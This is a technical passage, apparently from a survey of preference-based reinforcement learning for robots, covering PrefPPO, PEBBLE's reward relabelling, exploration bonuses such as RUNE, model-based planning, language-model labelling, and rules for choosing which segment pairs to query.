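Ant was the only task where human answers clearly beat scripted ones. The instructions told the contractors to prefer an upright robot and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The task's own reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage therefore seems to have come from a good instruction, which the contractors passed on through their choices. Each human result comes from a single run, and Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the schedule.

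The same settings also produced behaviours for which there was no reward function. Hopper learned to backflip, and Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, which took a person less than an hour to answer. The researchers answered the queries themselves. Success can only be judged from videos, but it is fairly easy to see whether a robot flips, lands upright and does it again.

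### Why the questions can't all come first

Christiano and colleagues highlight the poor results they got when they put all their queries to a scripted teacher at the start of training. This schedule would be convenient for a human teacher, but the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximised this part could behave bizarrely, like the Pong player described earlier.

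Something similar could happen to Hopper. Its early clips mostly show different ways of falling, and a model fitted to them may learn that leaning forward is good. That is true for a robot that can't yet stand, but a policy that maximises the learned reward may dive. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for high predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions will be overestimates. If queries continue, the dive appears in the clips, the teacher rejects it, and the retrained model scores it lower. Every method that collects new experience benefits from this correction.

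### PrefPPO

Later researchers mostly know the 2017 method through a newer version. As a baseline for *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues kept its reward learning and its way of choosing queries but replaced TRPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They called the result Preference PPO, often shortened to PrefPPO. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

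The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the updated policy is to take the recorded action. Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. This cap has much the same purpose as TRPO's limit but needs only ordinary gradient steps. PPO can also make several passes over a batch before discarding it. For the four-legged robot, 16 simulated copies each took 500 steps, for a batch of 8,000 transitions.

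PrefPPO fell short of its own true-reward baseline on the running cheetah, the walking biped and the walking quadruped, even with 2,100 scripted answers. In the same experiments, PEBBLE matched its baseline with 1,400. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on the walking biped. After 4 million steps and 1,000 scripted answers, PrefPPO's best score averaged 719, or 77% of the 931 that PPO achieved on the true reward. The near-matches reported in 2017 evidently don't carry over to every task and every baseline.

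Some of the shortfall may come from exploration. Lee and colleagues set PrefPPO's entropy bonus to zero, although this was the one TRPO setting the 2017 researchers had needed to change. When they gave PrefPPO a period of free exploration before the first queries, it performed better on the biped and quadruped tasks. They didn't report a test of the entropy bonus, so its effect is unclear.

### When steps are cheap

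*Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), which trains four-legged robots without preferences, illustrates how little hardware simulated experience now requires. It runs PPO in 4,096 parallel simulations on a single consumer graphics card. That many robots would accumulate the 70 hours of experience behind Hopper's backflip in about one simulated minute. On-policy learning suits such a simulator because each batch can be both large and fresh, but it would be a poor choice for training directly on a physical robot.

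The trade has worked for drones, for example. Merk and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Training took 30 million steps across 50 parallel simulations, equivalent to 167 hours of flight at the real drone's rate of 50 commands a second. The whole session, including the time a person spent answering 1,000 queries, took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

Their method, REC, changes how PrefPPO uses its ensemble. It treats the reward at each step as uncertain, with the disagreement among five networks as the standard deviation. If $m_i$ is the total mean reward of segment $i$ and $v_i$ the total variance, then

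$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in reward therefore counts for less when the networks disagree. During policy training, REC adds a random bonus that tends to be larger where they disagree, which encourages the drone to explore there. It also resets the worst network before each refit.

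With 1,000 scripted answers, REC reached 88% of the score of PPO trained on a hand-written reward, and PrefPPO reached 55%. The ranking of the methods is uncertain, because these are averages of three runs with very large spreads, and adding the bonus without the resets gave a worse result than plain PrefPPO. The best policy from each method flew the loops on a real drone. With the same settings and only human answers, the drone also learned a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

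### Legged robots in 2025 and 2026

DAPPER, LAPP and MAPL, the main preference-based systems for legged robots, all use PPO or a variant of it. They build on tools for massively parallel simulation in which PPO was already the standard learner, so convenience probably influenced the choice.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) takes the most advantage of how quickly steps can be collected. Each time the reward model changes, it trains a new policy from random weights instead of continuing with the old one. Each policy trains for 4.9 million steps, equivalent to 27 hours of walking. This takes 12 to 13 minutes, after which a person would need about 70 seconds to answer ten queries. Starting over is meant to produce more varied behavior. A policy that continues from the last one tends to move in much the same way, and people often can't choose between two nearly identical walks.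 In a test with five participants, they answered "can't decide" for about 60% of the most similar pairs.

DAPPER keeps its earlier policies and compares the new one with them. It also trains a second network to predict whether a person could tell two policies apart, and adds that prediction to the reward. When a program answered in place of a person, DAPPER needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods, including PEBBLE. Despite the retraining, it finished in about half the time of the fastest version of a baseline that kept its policy.

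The learned crawling gait worked on a real ANYmal robot, but the tasks were narrow. Hand-written constraints already made the robot walk forward at the right speed, and preferences adjusted only two to six chosen features, such as body height and foot timing, which the reward model received directly. The tenfold saving may not hold for preferences that nobody has reduced to a few numbers.

*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human teacher with GPT-4o mini, a small language model that receives the robot's speeds, angles and foot contacts as numbers. Labelling for one policy costs about $3. PPO then maximises the learned reward plus a hand-written one. The combination raised success in a two-handed pouring task from 92% to 99%, and it changed a four-legged robot's stepping rate from 2.8 steps a second to 4.5 or 1.7, depending on the instruction.

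It also taught a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, to do a complete backflip. With the hand-written reward alone, the robot rotated only 49 degrees on average. The robot had considerable help in both cases. It first learned to jump, began some attempts in mid-air and weighed less during training than in the final test.

LAPP also discards old answers. It refits the reward model only to comparisons from the latest stretch of training, and the language model's criteria change as the robot improves, for example by starting with standing and adding gait later. When Jian and colleagues used the same number of answers drawn from the whole of training, the robot's backflip rotation fell to 40 degrees. Christiano and colleagues had similarly kept only the latest 3,000 answers in their video game experiments. Discarding answers is much easier to justify in LAPP, because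 the language model supplies them for a few dollars.

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the hand-written reward and found that LAPP's learned reward alone failed to produce a useful walk on any of four terrains. Their method uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare each pair separately on speed, stability and smoothness, and fits a score to each quality. On 100 test pairs, the model's choices agreed with the corresponding parts of an expert's reward 88%, 76% and 98% of the time, while LAPP's single overall judgement agreed with the full reward 68% of the time. With 500 labelled pairs, MAPL did at least as well as the expert's reward on all four terrains and better on some.

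That comparison slightly favours MAPL because it measures how well the robot follows a commanded speed, whereas the expert's reward also penalises things like high torque and collisions. Chen and colleagues also chose the weights of the three scores by hand and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles, so MAPL still involves some reward design.

MAPL doesn't use the combined score $g$ directly as the reward. It uses the change in score, $r_t = g(s_t) - g(s_{t-1})$, and results were much worse without this step. One likely benefit is that it removes the unknown constant that comparisons leave in a reward. Adding the same number to every score doesn't alter the differences, so the constant can no longer make falling early look better or worse. If a run continues indefinitely, the goal also stays the same:

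$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\left[g(s_t) - g(s_{t-1})\right] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} g(s_t) - g(s_0).$$

The starting score $g(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that is best for the differences is also best for the scores themselves.

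## Off-policy algorithms: storing experience and relabelling it

A single physical robot collects experience much more slowly than a graphics card simulating thousands of robots. Off-policy learning needs less new experience because it trains on each step many times, but the rewards stored in its replay buffer become outdated as the reward model changes. PEBBLE, the 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, corrects them by relabelling the stored steps with the updated model, and many later off-policy methods build on it.

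### How stored rewards go out of date

A transition in the buffer consists of a state, the robot's action, the next state and a reward. The states and the action stay correct because they record what happened, but the reward is only what the reward model predicted at the time.

An off-policy learner uses these transitions to train a critic, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$. For each transition, it moves the estimate towards a target:

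$$y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose early in training the reward model gives the Hopper robot a reward of 0.8 for leaning far forward. The discount factor is 0.99 and the critic values the next state at 5, so the critic's target is $0.8 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.75$. The teacher then rejects several clips in which the robot dives to the floor, and the refitted model assigns the same step a reward of −0.2. With the new reward, the target is $-0.2 + 4.95 = 4.75$. But a learner that reads the old reward from its buffer keeps training the critic towards 5.75, which encourages the policy to go on leaning.

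Outdated rewards soon outnumber current ones in the replay buffer. If the reward model changes every 10,000 steps, by step 500,000 only the latest 2% of the buffer has rewards from the newest version. Two nearly identical steps can have very different rewards just because the robot took them at different times, and the critic learns a blend of those rewards.

Relabelling uses the new reward model to recompute the reward for every stored state and action, and overwrites the old reward. This corrects the first term of the target immediately, but the next-state value of 5 still comes from a critic trained on the old rewards. That value would be right if the robot could expect a reward of 0.05 at every later step, because $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. If the new model lowers those later rewards to 0.02, the right value is 2 and the right target is $-0.2 + 0.99 \times 2 = 1.78$. The relabelled target of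 4.75 is therefore still about 3 too high.

Further training removes the remaining error, because the targets for the next state now use corrected rewards too. This can be slow if the robot keeps passing through similar states, since each round of updates then removes only 1% of the error that is left, and halving it takes about 69 rounds. Without relabelling, the critic would keep learning from the wrong rewards until new experience outweighed the old.

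### PEBBLE step by step

**Exploring without a teacher.** PEBBLE's initial 10,000 steps of exploration are a form of unsupervised pre-training, in which the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal H(s) = -\mathbb E\left[\log p(s)\right],$$

which is high when the robot spreads its time over many different states. Nobody knows the density $p(s)$, but the distances between stored states give an estimate. If a state consists of $n$ numbers, and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among $N$ stored states is at distance $d$, the density around it is roughly proportional to $k/(N d^{\,n})$. The negative logarithm of this is $n \log d$ plus a constant. PEBBLE therefore uses the reward

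$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$. A state in a crowded region earns little, and doubling the distance to the neighbour adds 0.69. The distance treats all the numbers in the state alike, so a joint velocity with a wide range can count for more than the robot's height. The bonus also has no connection to what the teacher wants. Its purpose is to give the teacher something to compare.

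The program then pauses for a feedback session. It shows the teacher pairs of segments from the buffer, then fits the ensemble of three reward networks to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike the 2017 program, PEBBLE doesn't do this in parallel with policy training, so the reward stays fixed between sessions.

Relabelling recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer. The transitions from pre-training, which until then carried only a novelty bonus, thus become training data for the teacher's task.

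**Training the policy.** PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a critic and a policy together. The critic's target is

$$y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\left[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The learner draws the next action $a'$ from the current policy instead of using the action the robot took at the time. This makes old transitions usable, because the buffer supplies only the simulator's response to an action. SAC then adjusts the policy to increase $Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term rewards randomness in proportion to $\alpha$, which should help when the reward changes, as with TRPO's entropy bonus in the 2017 experiments.

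$\bar Q$ is a slow-moving copy of the critic, which keeps the targets steady. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran PEBBLE with a copy that moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second training step. At that rate, the copy takes about 280 training steps to close half of any gap between it and the critic, which adds to the delay before a new reward is fully reflected in the targets.

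The robot then collects more experience with the improved policy, and the teacher answers another session of queries. This repeats until the query budget runs out, after which the reward model stays fixed and SAC continues training with it.

### What relabelling costs

The teacher compares clips, not their predicted rewards, so the preferences remain valid when the reward model changes. The program can therefore relabel a million transitions without asking the teacher any new questions.

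Relabelling also requires only modest computation. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 queries in sessions of 100, with 10,000 environment steps between sessions. By the hundredth session, the buffer holds about a million transitions and the program has recomputed some 50 million rewards. Over the same period, SAC draws about 512 million transitions for training, assuming one training step per environment step and their batch size of 512. Relabelling a transition only requires the outputs of three small reward networks, while each transition drawn for training is used to compute updates to the critic and the policy.

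A program can instead calculate each reward when the learner draws the transition. imitation's *Developer Guide* describes a component that does this by wrapping the replay buffer and returning transitions with rewards from a given function. The rewards are then always current, and no bulk pass is necessary. In the drawer example, though, this would take 512 million reward calculations rather than 50 million. Calculating on demand can take fewer calculations than bulk relabelling when the reward model changes very often. With a new version every 500 steps, for instance, it takes fewer once the buffer holds more than 256,000 transitions.

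Relabelling the whole buffer is still common. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does it after every update to a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences, although its learner chooses from a short list of actions rather than from a continuous range. Other variants change which transitions the learner trains on. For example, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) mixes recent experience with samples from the full buffer.

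### The evidence for relabelling and pre-training

Lee and colleagues tested the two techniques on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding pre-training made the robot learn faster and perform better by the end of training. They attribute the effect of relabelling to the agent's robustness to a changing reward, which fits the arithmetic above. They say pre-training helps because more varied clips lead to a better-shaped reward.

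Relabelling probably helps on other tasks too, because any off-policy learner with a changing reward will have outdated rewards in its replay buffer. The value of pre-training should depend more on the robot, since a body that hardly moves under random actions has more to gain than an arm that already sweeps through much of its workspace. Pre-training with free exploration also helped PrefPPO, an on-policy method, so the benefit isn't specific to off-policy learning.

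### Behaviours taught by people

For tasks without a reward function, Lee and colleagues had people answer the queries. A cart learned to swing a pole round and Hopper learned to backflip with 50 queries each, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg with 200. Each clip lasted one second, so 50 queries of two clips each required less than two minutes of footage. No behaviour took more than an hour of human time.

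OpenAI used about 900 queries for its 2017 backflip, so a recognisable backflip from 50 queries is strong evidence that 900 was far from the minimum. The comparison doesn't establish an eighteenfold saving, because nobody scored the two flips on a common scale, and the clips and the rest of the training set-up also differed.

Walker learned its two-legged gait from 200 human choices, although the task already had a reward. The benchmark rewards the robot for keeping its torso high and upright and for moving forward, but not for how it uses its legs. The one-legged gait already earned the maximum score, so normalised return can't measure the improvement.

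### The switch from exploring to learning the task

When pre-training ends, the reward switches from novelty to the teacher's preferences. A critic that has learned to value unfamiliar states is then a poor basis for updating the policy, and PEBBLE's published code resets it to random weights at this point. The policy keeps what it has learned, but its updates now depend on an untrained critic and a reward model trained on only a few of the teacher's answers.

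*RIME* (2024), which studies teachers who make mistakes, reports a significant drop in performance at this switch. Wrong answers bias the reward model, the critic learns from the biased rewards, and the policy loses much of what it gained by exploring. *RIME* therefore trains the reward model during pre-training to predict the novelty bonus, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The reward model and the critic are then consistent when the teacher's first answers arrive, so neither has to start from scratch. After 20,000 steps of pre-training, this reduced the drop and sped up recovery. However, the reward model initially gives higher rewards for novelty, which the teacher's answers then have to correct.

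An engineer may also have a rough idea of the reward already. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) keeps this prior reward and uses the teacher's answers to learn only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_{\text{prior}}(s,a) + \hat r_{\text{residual}}(s,a)$$

The robot has a reward to optimize from the first step, and the method runs without novelty-seeking pre-training. It improved sample efficiency on tasks with numerical states and on tasks with camera images. But even a rough reward can be hard to write for tasks like the backflip, and such tasks may have no useful prior.

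In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on recorded comparisons from several source tasks, then use it to start learning a new task. A second network learns to represent the difference between the two segments in a pair. As the robot practises the new task, the program matches its unlabelled pairs to labelled pairs from the old tasks and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. The robot needs no human labels for the new task, and Wang and colleagues report results that match or exceed those of methods that use them. The approach assumes that people's preferences overlap across tasks, for example that they prefer steady contact with objects and no wasted movement. It has no obvious way to discover a preference specific to the new task.

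### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE stops paying the robot for novelty once the teacher starts answering. Liang and colleagues argued that it should keep exploring, but in places where the reward model is unsure. Their method, RUNE, measures this uncertainty by the standard deviation of the three reward networks' predictions and adds it to the average prediction:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

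The bonus is close to zero where the teacher's answers have settled the reward, because the networks' predictions agree there. It encourages the robot to visit places where the predictions differ, and these visits supply segments for the next queries. RUNE needs no networks beyond those PEBBLE already has, but it needs more relabelling because both the mean and the standard deviation of the predictions change with each refit, and the program stores both after every session.

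The bonus is small and short-lived. Liang and colleagues set $\beta_0$ to 0.05, and the networks' outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.06 per step. It halves about every 69,000 steps at the slowest of the three decay rates they tried and about every 700 at the fastest. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from what the robot discovers early in training.

The RUNE experiments used six Meta-World tasks and an error-free scripted teacher. The table gives the success rate at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

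| Task | Full / half budget of queries | PEBBLE, full | RUNE, full | PEBBLE, half | RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 10,000 / 5,000 | 98% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep into | 10,000 / 5,000 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Door unlock | 5,000 / 2,500 | 66% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Door open | 4,000 / 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door close | 1,000 / 500 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
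| Window close | 1,000 / 500 | 94% | 100% | 86% | 99% |

On every task, RUNE with half the queries did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. At three to five seconds per query, 10,000 answers would take a person eight to fourteen hours, so halving the number would save four to seven hours. The bonus also helped on-policy learning. On a button-pressing task, PrefPPO succeeded 46% of the time with 20,000 queries, and 51% of the time with the bonus and 10,000 queries.

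The individual differences are less certain than the overall pattern. PEBBLE's 80% on sweeping with the full budget has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. A single run could account for the whole gap to 100%. Liang and colleagues also reported RUNE's results with the best of the decay rates they tried but kept PEBBLE's original settings, which favours RUNE when results vary so much from run to run.

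Other tests suggest that RUNE's bonus improves the reward model. On the door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, by a measure designed to ignore harmless differences such as scale. The states for this comparison came from a random policy, so it is weaker evidence about the reward in states that only a skilled robot reaches. Three established exploration bonuses, based on state entropy or on errors in predicting the next state, also made PEBBLE learn faster, though RUNE did best on all the tasks. Part of RUNE's gain may therefore come from exploring longer, whichever bonus is used.

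Later methods direct exploration more closely. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, give a bonus for states that the teacher seems to favour but the robot has seldom visited. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward model is reliable only for behaviour like the segments people have compared, so they encourage exploration near the current policy, in regions those segments don't yet cover. This seems a better use of the teacher's time than reducing uncertainty everywhere, because a wrong reward does little damage in states the policy is unlikely to reach.

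### Correcting the critic too

Relabelling doesn't change the networks, so early mistakes can persist in both the critic and the reward model. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, found that a reward model can overfit to the first answers, which leads to overestimated values. Their method, PoLiCER, uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset a reward network together with its critic. It keeps the answers and stored experience, so the new networks can relearn from the full record. Combined with a different way of choosing queries, these resets outperformed earlier methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

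A related problem arises when a person takes over from a physical robot that has gone wrong. If the attempt then succeeds, ordinary critic updates pass the reward for success back to the robot's earlier mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces PACT, which learns from these interventions rather than from queries. It treats each intervention as a sign that the person preferred different actions, and lowers the critic's values for the steps leading up to it.

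On five real-robot tasks, the critic of HIL-SERL, an existing method, overestimated the return from these poor stretches by 0.019 to 0.114, while PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.042 to 0.152. PACT removed the overestimation but did not make the values more accurate by this measure, since its absolute error was larger on four of the five tasks. However, the measure is biased because the returns come from attempts that a person rescued. The robot would have done worse alone, so an estimate below those returns may be more accurate.

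### Planning with a learned dynamics model

A method can avoid stale reward values by not storing any. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict how an action changes the state, and uses it in place of the real environment. Predicting the next state doesn't require a reward, so the network's training data stays valid when the teacher's answers change the reward model.

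Their method, MoP-RL, starts by collecting experience, either with random actions or with a bonus for unfamiliar states. It fits the dynamics model to this experience by minimising the squared error of the predicted change. To choose an action, it then plans:

1. Sample many sequences of actions from a normal distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the dynamics model and add up the learned rewards, plus an exploration bonus.
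3. Keep the best sequences, fit a new normal distribution to them and sample again.
4. After several rounds, carry out only the first action of the average sequence, then plan again from the new state.

A refitted reward model affects the next plan immediately, because there is no critic to update first. But the planner counts only the rewards within the sequences it evaluates, whereas a critic also estimates the rewards that come after them.

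Planning also produces the queries. Its early rounds contain poor sequences and its later rounds better ones, so the imagined segments are varied, and the teacher can compare them without the robot carrying them out. If the reward model has started to give high reward to undesirable behaviour, the teacher sees this in the plans and can correct the model before the robot acts on it.

MoP-RL can also use a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to copy them, then runs that policy inside the dynamics model with varying amounts of random noise. It ranks the resulting segments on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour, and uses the rankings to train an initial reward model without extra environment steps or queries.

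Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE. They gave each method 60 error-free scripted answers for a maze with coordinates, 1,000 for the same maze with images, and 80 for an assistive robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. A rollout is one run of the task from start to finish. The table shows results for MoP-RL without demonstrations.

| Task | Method | Rollouts for exploration or dynamics | Rollouts for learning the task | Result |
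|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 average reward |
| Itch scratching | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 average reward |

MoP-RL used more rollouts than PEBBLE when those for the dynamics model are counted. It used 1,030 in the coordinate maze, compared with PEBBLE's 350, and ten times as many as PEBBLE in the itch-scratching task, though it also got a better result in that task. Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs significantly fewer interactions to learn a reward, which is true if only the rollouts for learning the task are counted. Those fell from 200 to 30 in the maze.

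The dynamics model describes the robot and its surroundings rather than anyone's preferences, so several people who want different things from the same robot can share it. They could also share PEBBLE's exploration data. If each method runs its first phase once for all $n$ people, the coordinate maze takes $1{,}000 + 30n$ rollouts with MoP-RL and $150 + 200n$ with PEBBLE. The totals are equal at five people, and MoP-RL needs fewer rollouts for six or more.

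The image maze is the one task where MoP-RL used fewer rollouts in total. With ten demonstrations, its success rate rose from 25% to 69% (11 of 16 attempts). PEBBLE failed completely, but this is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to images themselves. They also trained Hopper to backflip after 5,000 rollouts for the dynamics model. A program using the hand-written backflip formula from 2017 gave the answers, so this shows that planning can produce a flip, but not that people could teach one this way.

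Showing the teacher imagined behaviour is safer than performing it, but the robot still has to act randomly or seek out unfamiliar states to gather data for the dynamics model. The planner can also exploit errors in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a fall ends with the robot upright, a plan that includes the fall may score well, and the teacher will see only the imagined recovery.

More recent work uses learned models, often called world models. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) combines world models with people's reasons for their choices. For offline learning, *LEASE* (2024) uses a learned transition model to generate extra unlabelled behaviour for training the reward model.

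*RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to train and repair the world model itself. The model generates two predictions of what happens next, and the feedback favours the more accurate one. This is harder when states are continuous, because both predictions come from the same narrow distribution and are often almost equally accurate. Still, preference training nearly matched ordinary supervised training on two small tasks, with scores of 15.66 and 15.63 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Both tasks offer only three possible actions, so they don't test whether the method works for robots with continuous torques.

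## Choosing which pairs to ask about

A replay buffer contains far more pairs of segments than anyone could compare. When Hu and colleagues trained Walker with PEBBLE, the program picked each query from the latest 100 episodes, and the teacher answered 100 queries over the whole of training. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 50-step segments, so 100 episodes contain about 4.5 billion pairs.

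A program can choose pairs to ask about at random, or it can search for pairs whose answers would improve the reward model more. Searching takes no human time, because the program only has to run the reward model on pairs that nobody has compared yet. Even a modest reduction in queries would therefore be worthwhile, but it has been hard to achieve in experiments.

### The selection rules

**Uniform sampling** gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It doesn't need a reward model, and researchers use it as the baseline. Most other rules also start with a large batch of candidate pairs drawn uniformly at random. The program then scores each pair and sends the best ones to the teacher.

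**Entropy sampling** prefers pairs whose answer the model can't predict. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the teacher chooses the first segment, the score is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.29 bits when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95, and zero when the model is certain.

**Ensemble disagreement** needs several reward models. If they predict $p_1, \ldots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$, the score is the variance of the predictions:

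$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017, and PEBBLE uses it too.

**Expected information gain** measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which reward model is right:

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

The term $h(\bar p)$ is the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole. The average of the $h(p_m)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right, because even the right model allows for inconsistent answers from the teacher. Subtracting this average from $h(\bar p)$ gives the uncertainty that an answer can remove.

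The table compares the three scores for ensembles of three models.

| Predictions | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.135 | 0.48 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.019 | 0.14 |

When two segments show almost the same walk, all three models predict 0.5, meaning that the teacher is equally likely to prefer either segment. Neither answer would favour one model over another, so disagreement and information gain are both zero, but the pair has the highest possible entropy score.

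Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 that the teacher will choose the first segment, and each model is equally likely to be right at first. The uncertainty about which model is right is then 1.58 bits. Because the predictions differ, the teacher's answer can reduce this uncertainty. If the teacher chooses the first segment, Bayes' rule changes the models' probabilities from a third each to 3%, 33% and 63%, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.48 bits, to 1.11 bits. Choosing the second segment would reduce it by the same amount.

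Ranking pairs by disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' predictions, usually gives similar results to ranking them by information gain, but not always. With three models, predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have higher variance than 0.01, 0.01 and 0.3, but lower information gain. In the first case, all the predictions are near enough to 0.5 that either answer is compatible with every model. In the second, two models assign almost all the probability to one answer, so the other answer would be strong evidence against them.

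Both scores are limited by the quality of the ensemble. Three networks trained on the same few answers can make the same mistake, so a pair they agree on may be exactly the one the teacher should see.

**Coverage sampling** ignores the reward model and spreads the queries out. Lee and colleagues implemented it in B-Pref by joining all the states in a pair into one long list of numbers and measuring the distances between lists. The program then looks for a set of queries $C$ that keeps every candidate $x$ close to a chosen one:

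$$\min_{C}\; \max_{x}\; \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert$$

A program that chooses ten queries at once by uncertainty alone may pick ten near-copies of the same pair. A greedy diversity rule addresses this by repeatedly adding the candidate furthest from those already chosen. Hybrid rules shortlist uncertain pairs first, then choose pairs from the shortlist that differ from one another.

**Sampling from recent behaviour** picks pairs at random from the last few episodes, on the assumption that the teacher's time is best spent on what the robot does now.

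### Bayesian learning of small rewards

Information gain works best when the program can represent its uncertainty accurately, which is feasible for a reward with only a few adjustable numbers. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that an engineer has chosen, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane:

$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

If $x$ is the difference between two segments' feature totals, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first segment a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. Bayes' rule then combines a prior over the weights with all the answers so far:

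$$p(w \mid y_1,\ldots,y_n) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid w, x_i)$$

When there are only a few weights, a program can draw samples from this distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits more probable weights more often. The program then uses each sample as one model in the formula for information gain, and the estimate approaches the exact value as the number of samples grows.

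A case with two features shows why choosing queries can help so much. Suppose the teacher values both speed and smoothness, so the direction of $w$ lies within a 90-degree range, and only that direction is unknown. An error-free answer rules out the directions on one side of a line. If the program can always find a pair that halves the remaining range, five answers narrow it to about 3 degrees. If the five lines fall at random, the remaining range averages about 26 degrees, because many of the lines rule out only directions that earlier answers already excluded. Each further chosen query halves the range again, while random queries become less and less useful. Real teachers make mistakes, which reduces the advantage, and a neural network has thousands of weights rather than one angle.

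Dorsa Sadigh and coauthors took this approach in 2017, with a simulated car and a linear reward. Their program generated each pair of short drives so that either choice would remove as much of the probability over the reward weights as possible. The person had to wait while the program generated each pair, so in 2018 Erdem Biyik and Sadigh had the program choose pairs in batches and tried to keep the pairs in a batch from resembling one another.

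In 2020 Biyik and coauthors replaced removed probability with information gain. They pointed out that when a teacher answers with Bradley–Terry noise, removed probability, like entropy, rates two identical drives as an ideal query. Information gain also tends to choose questions that people find easier to answer, because it subtracts the expected uncertainty due to the teacher's own inconsistency.

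Another 2020 paper from the group dropped the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. It modeled the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs have similar outputs. The reward can then be nonlinear, for example highest at a moderate speed. Gaussian processes still need a short list of informative features, and the computation they require grows roughly with the cube of the number of answers.

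### Information gain for a neural network

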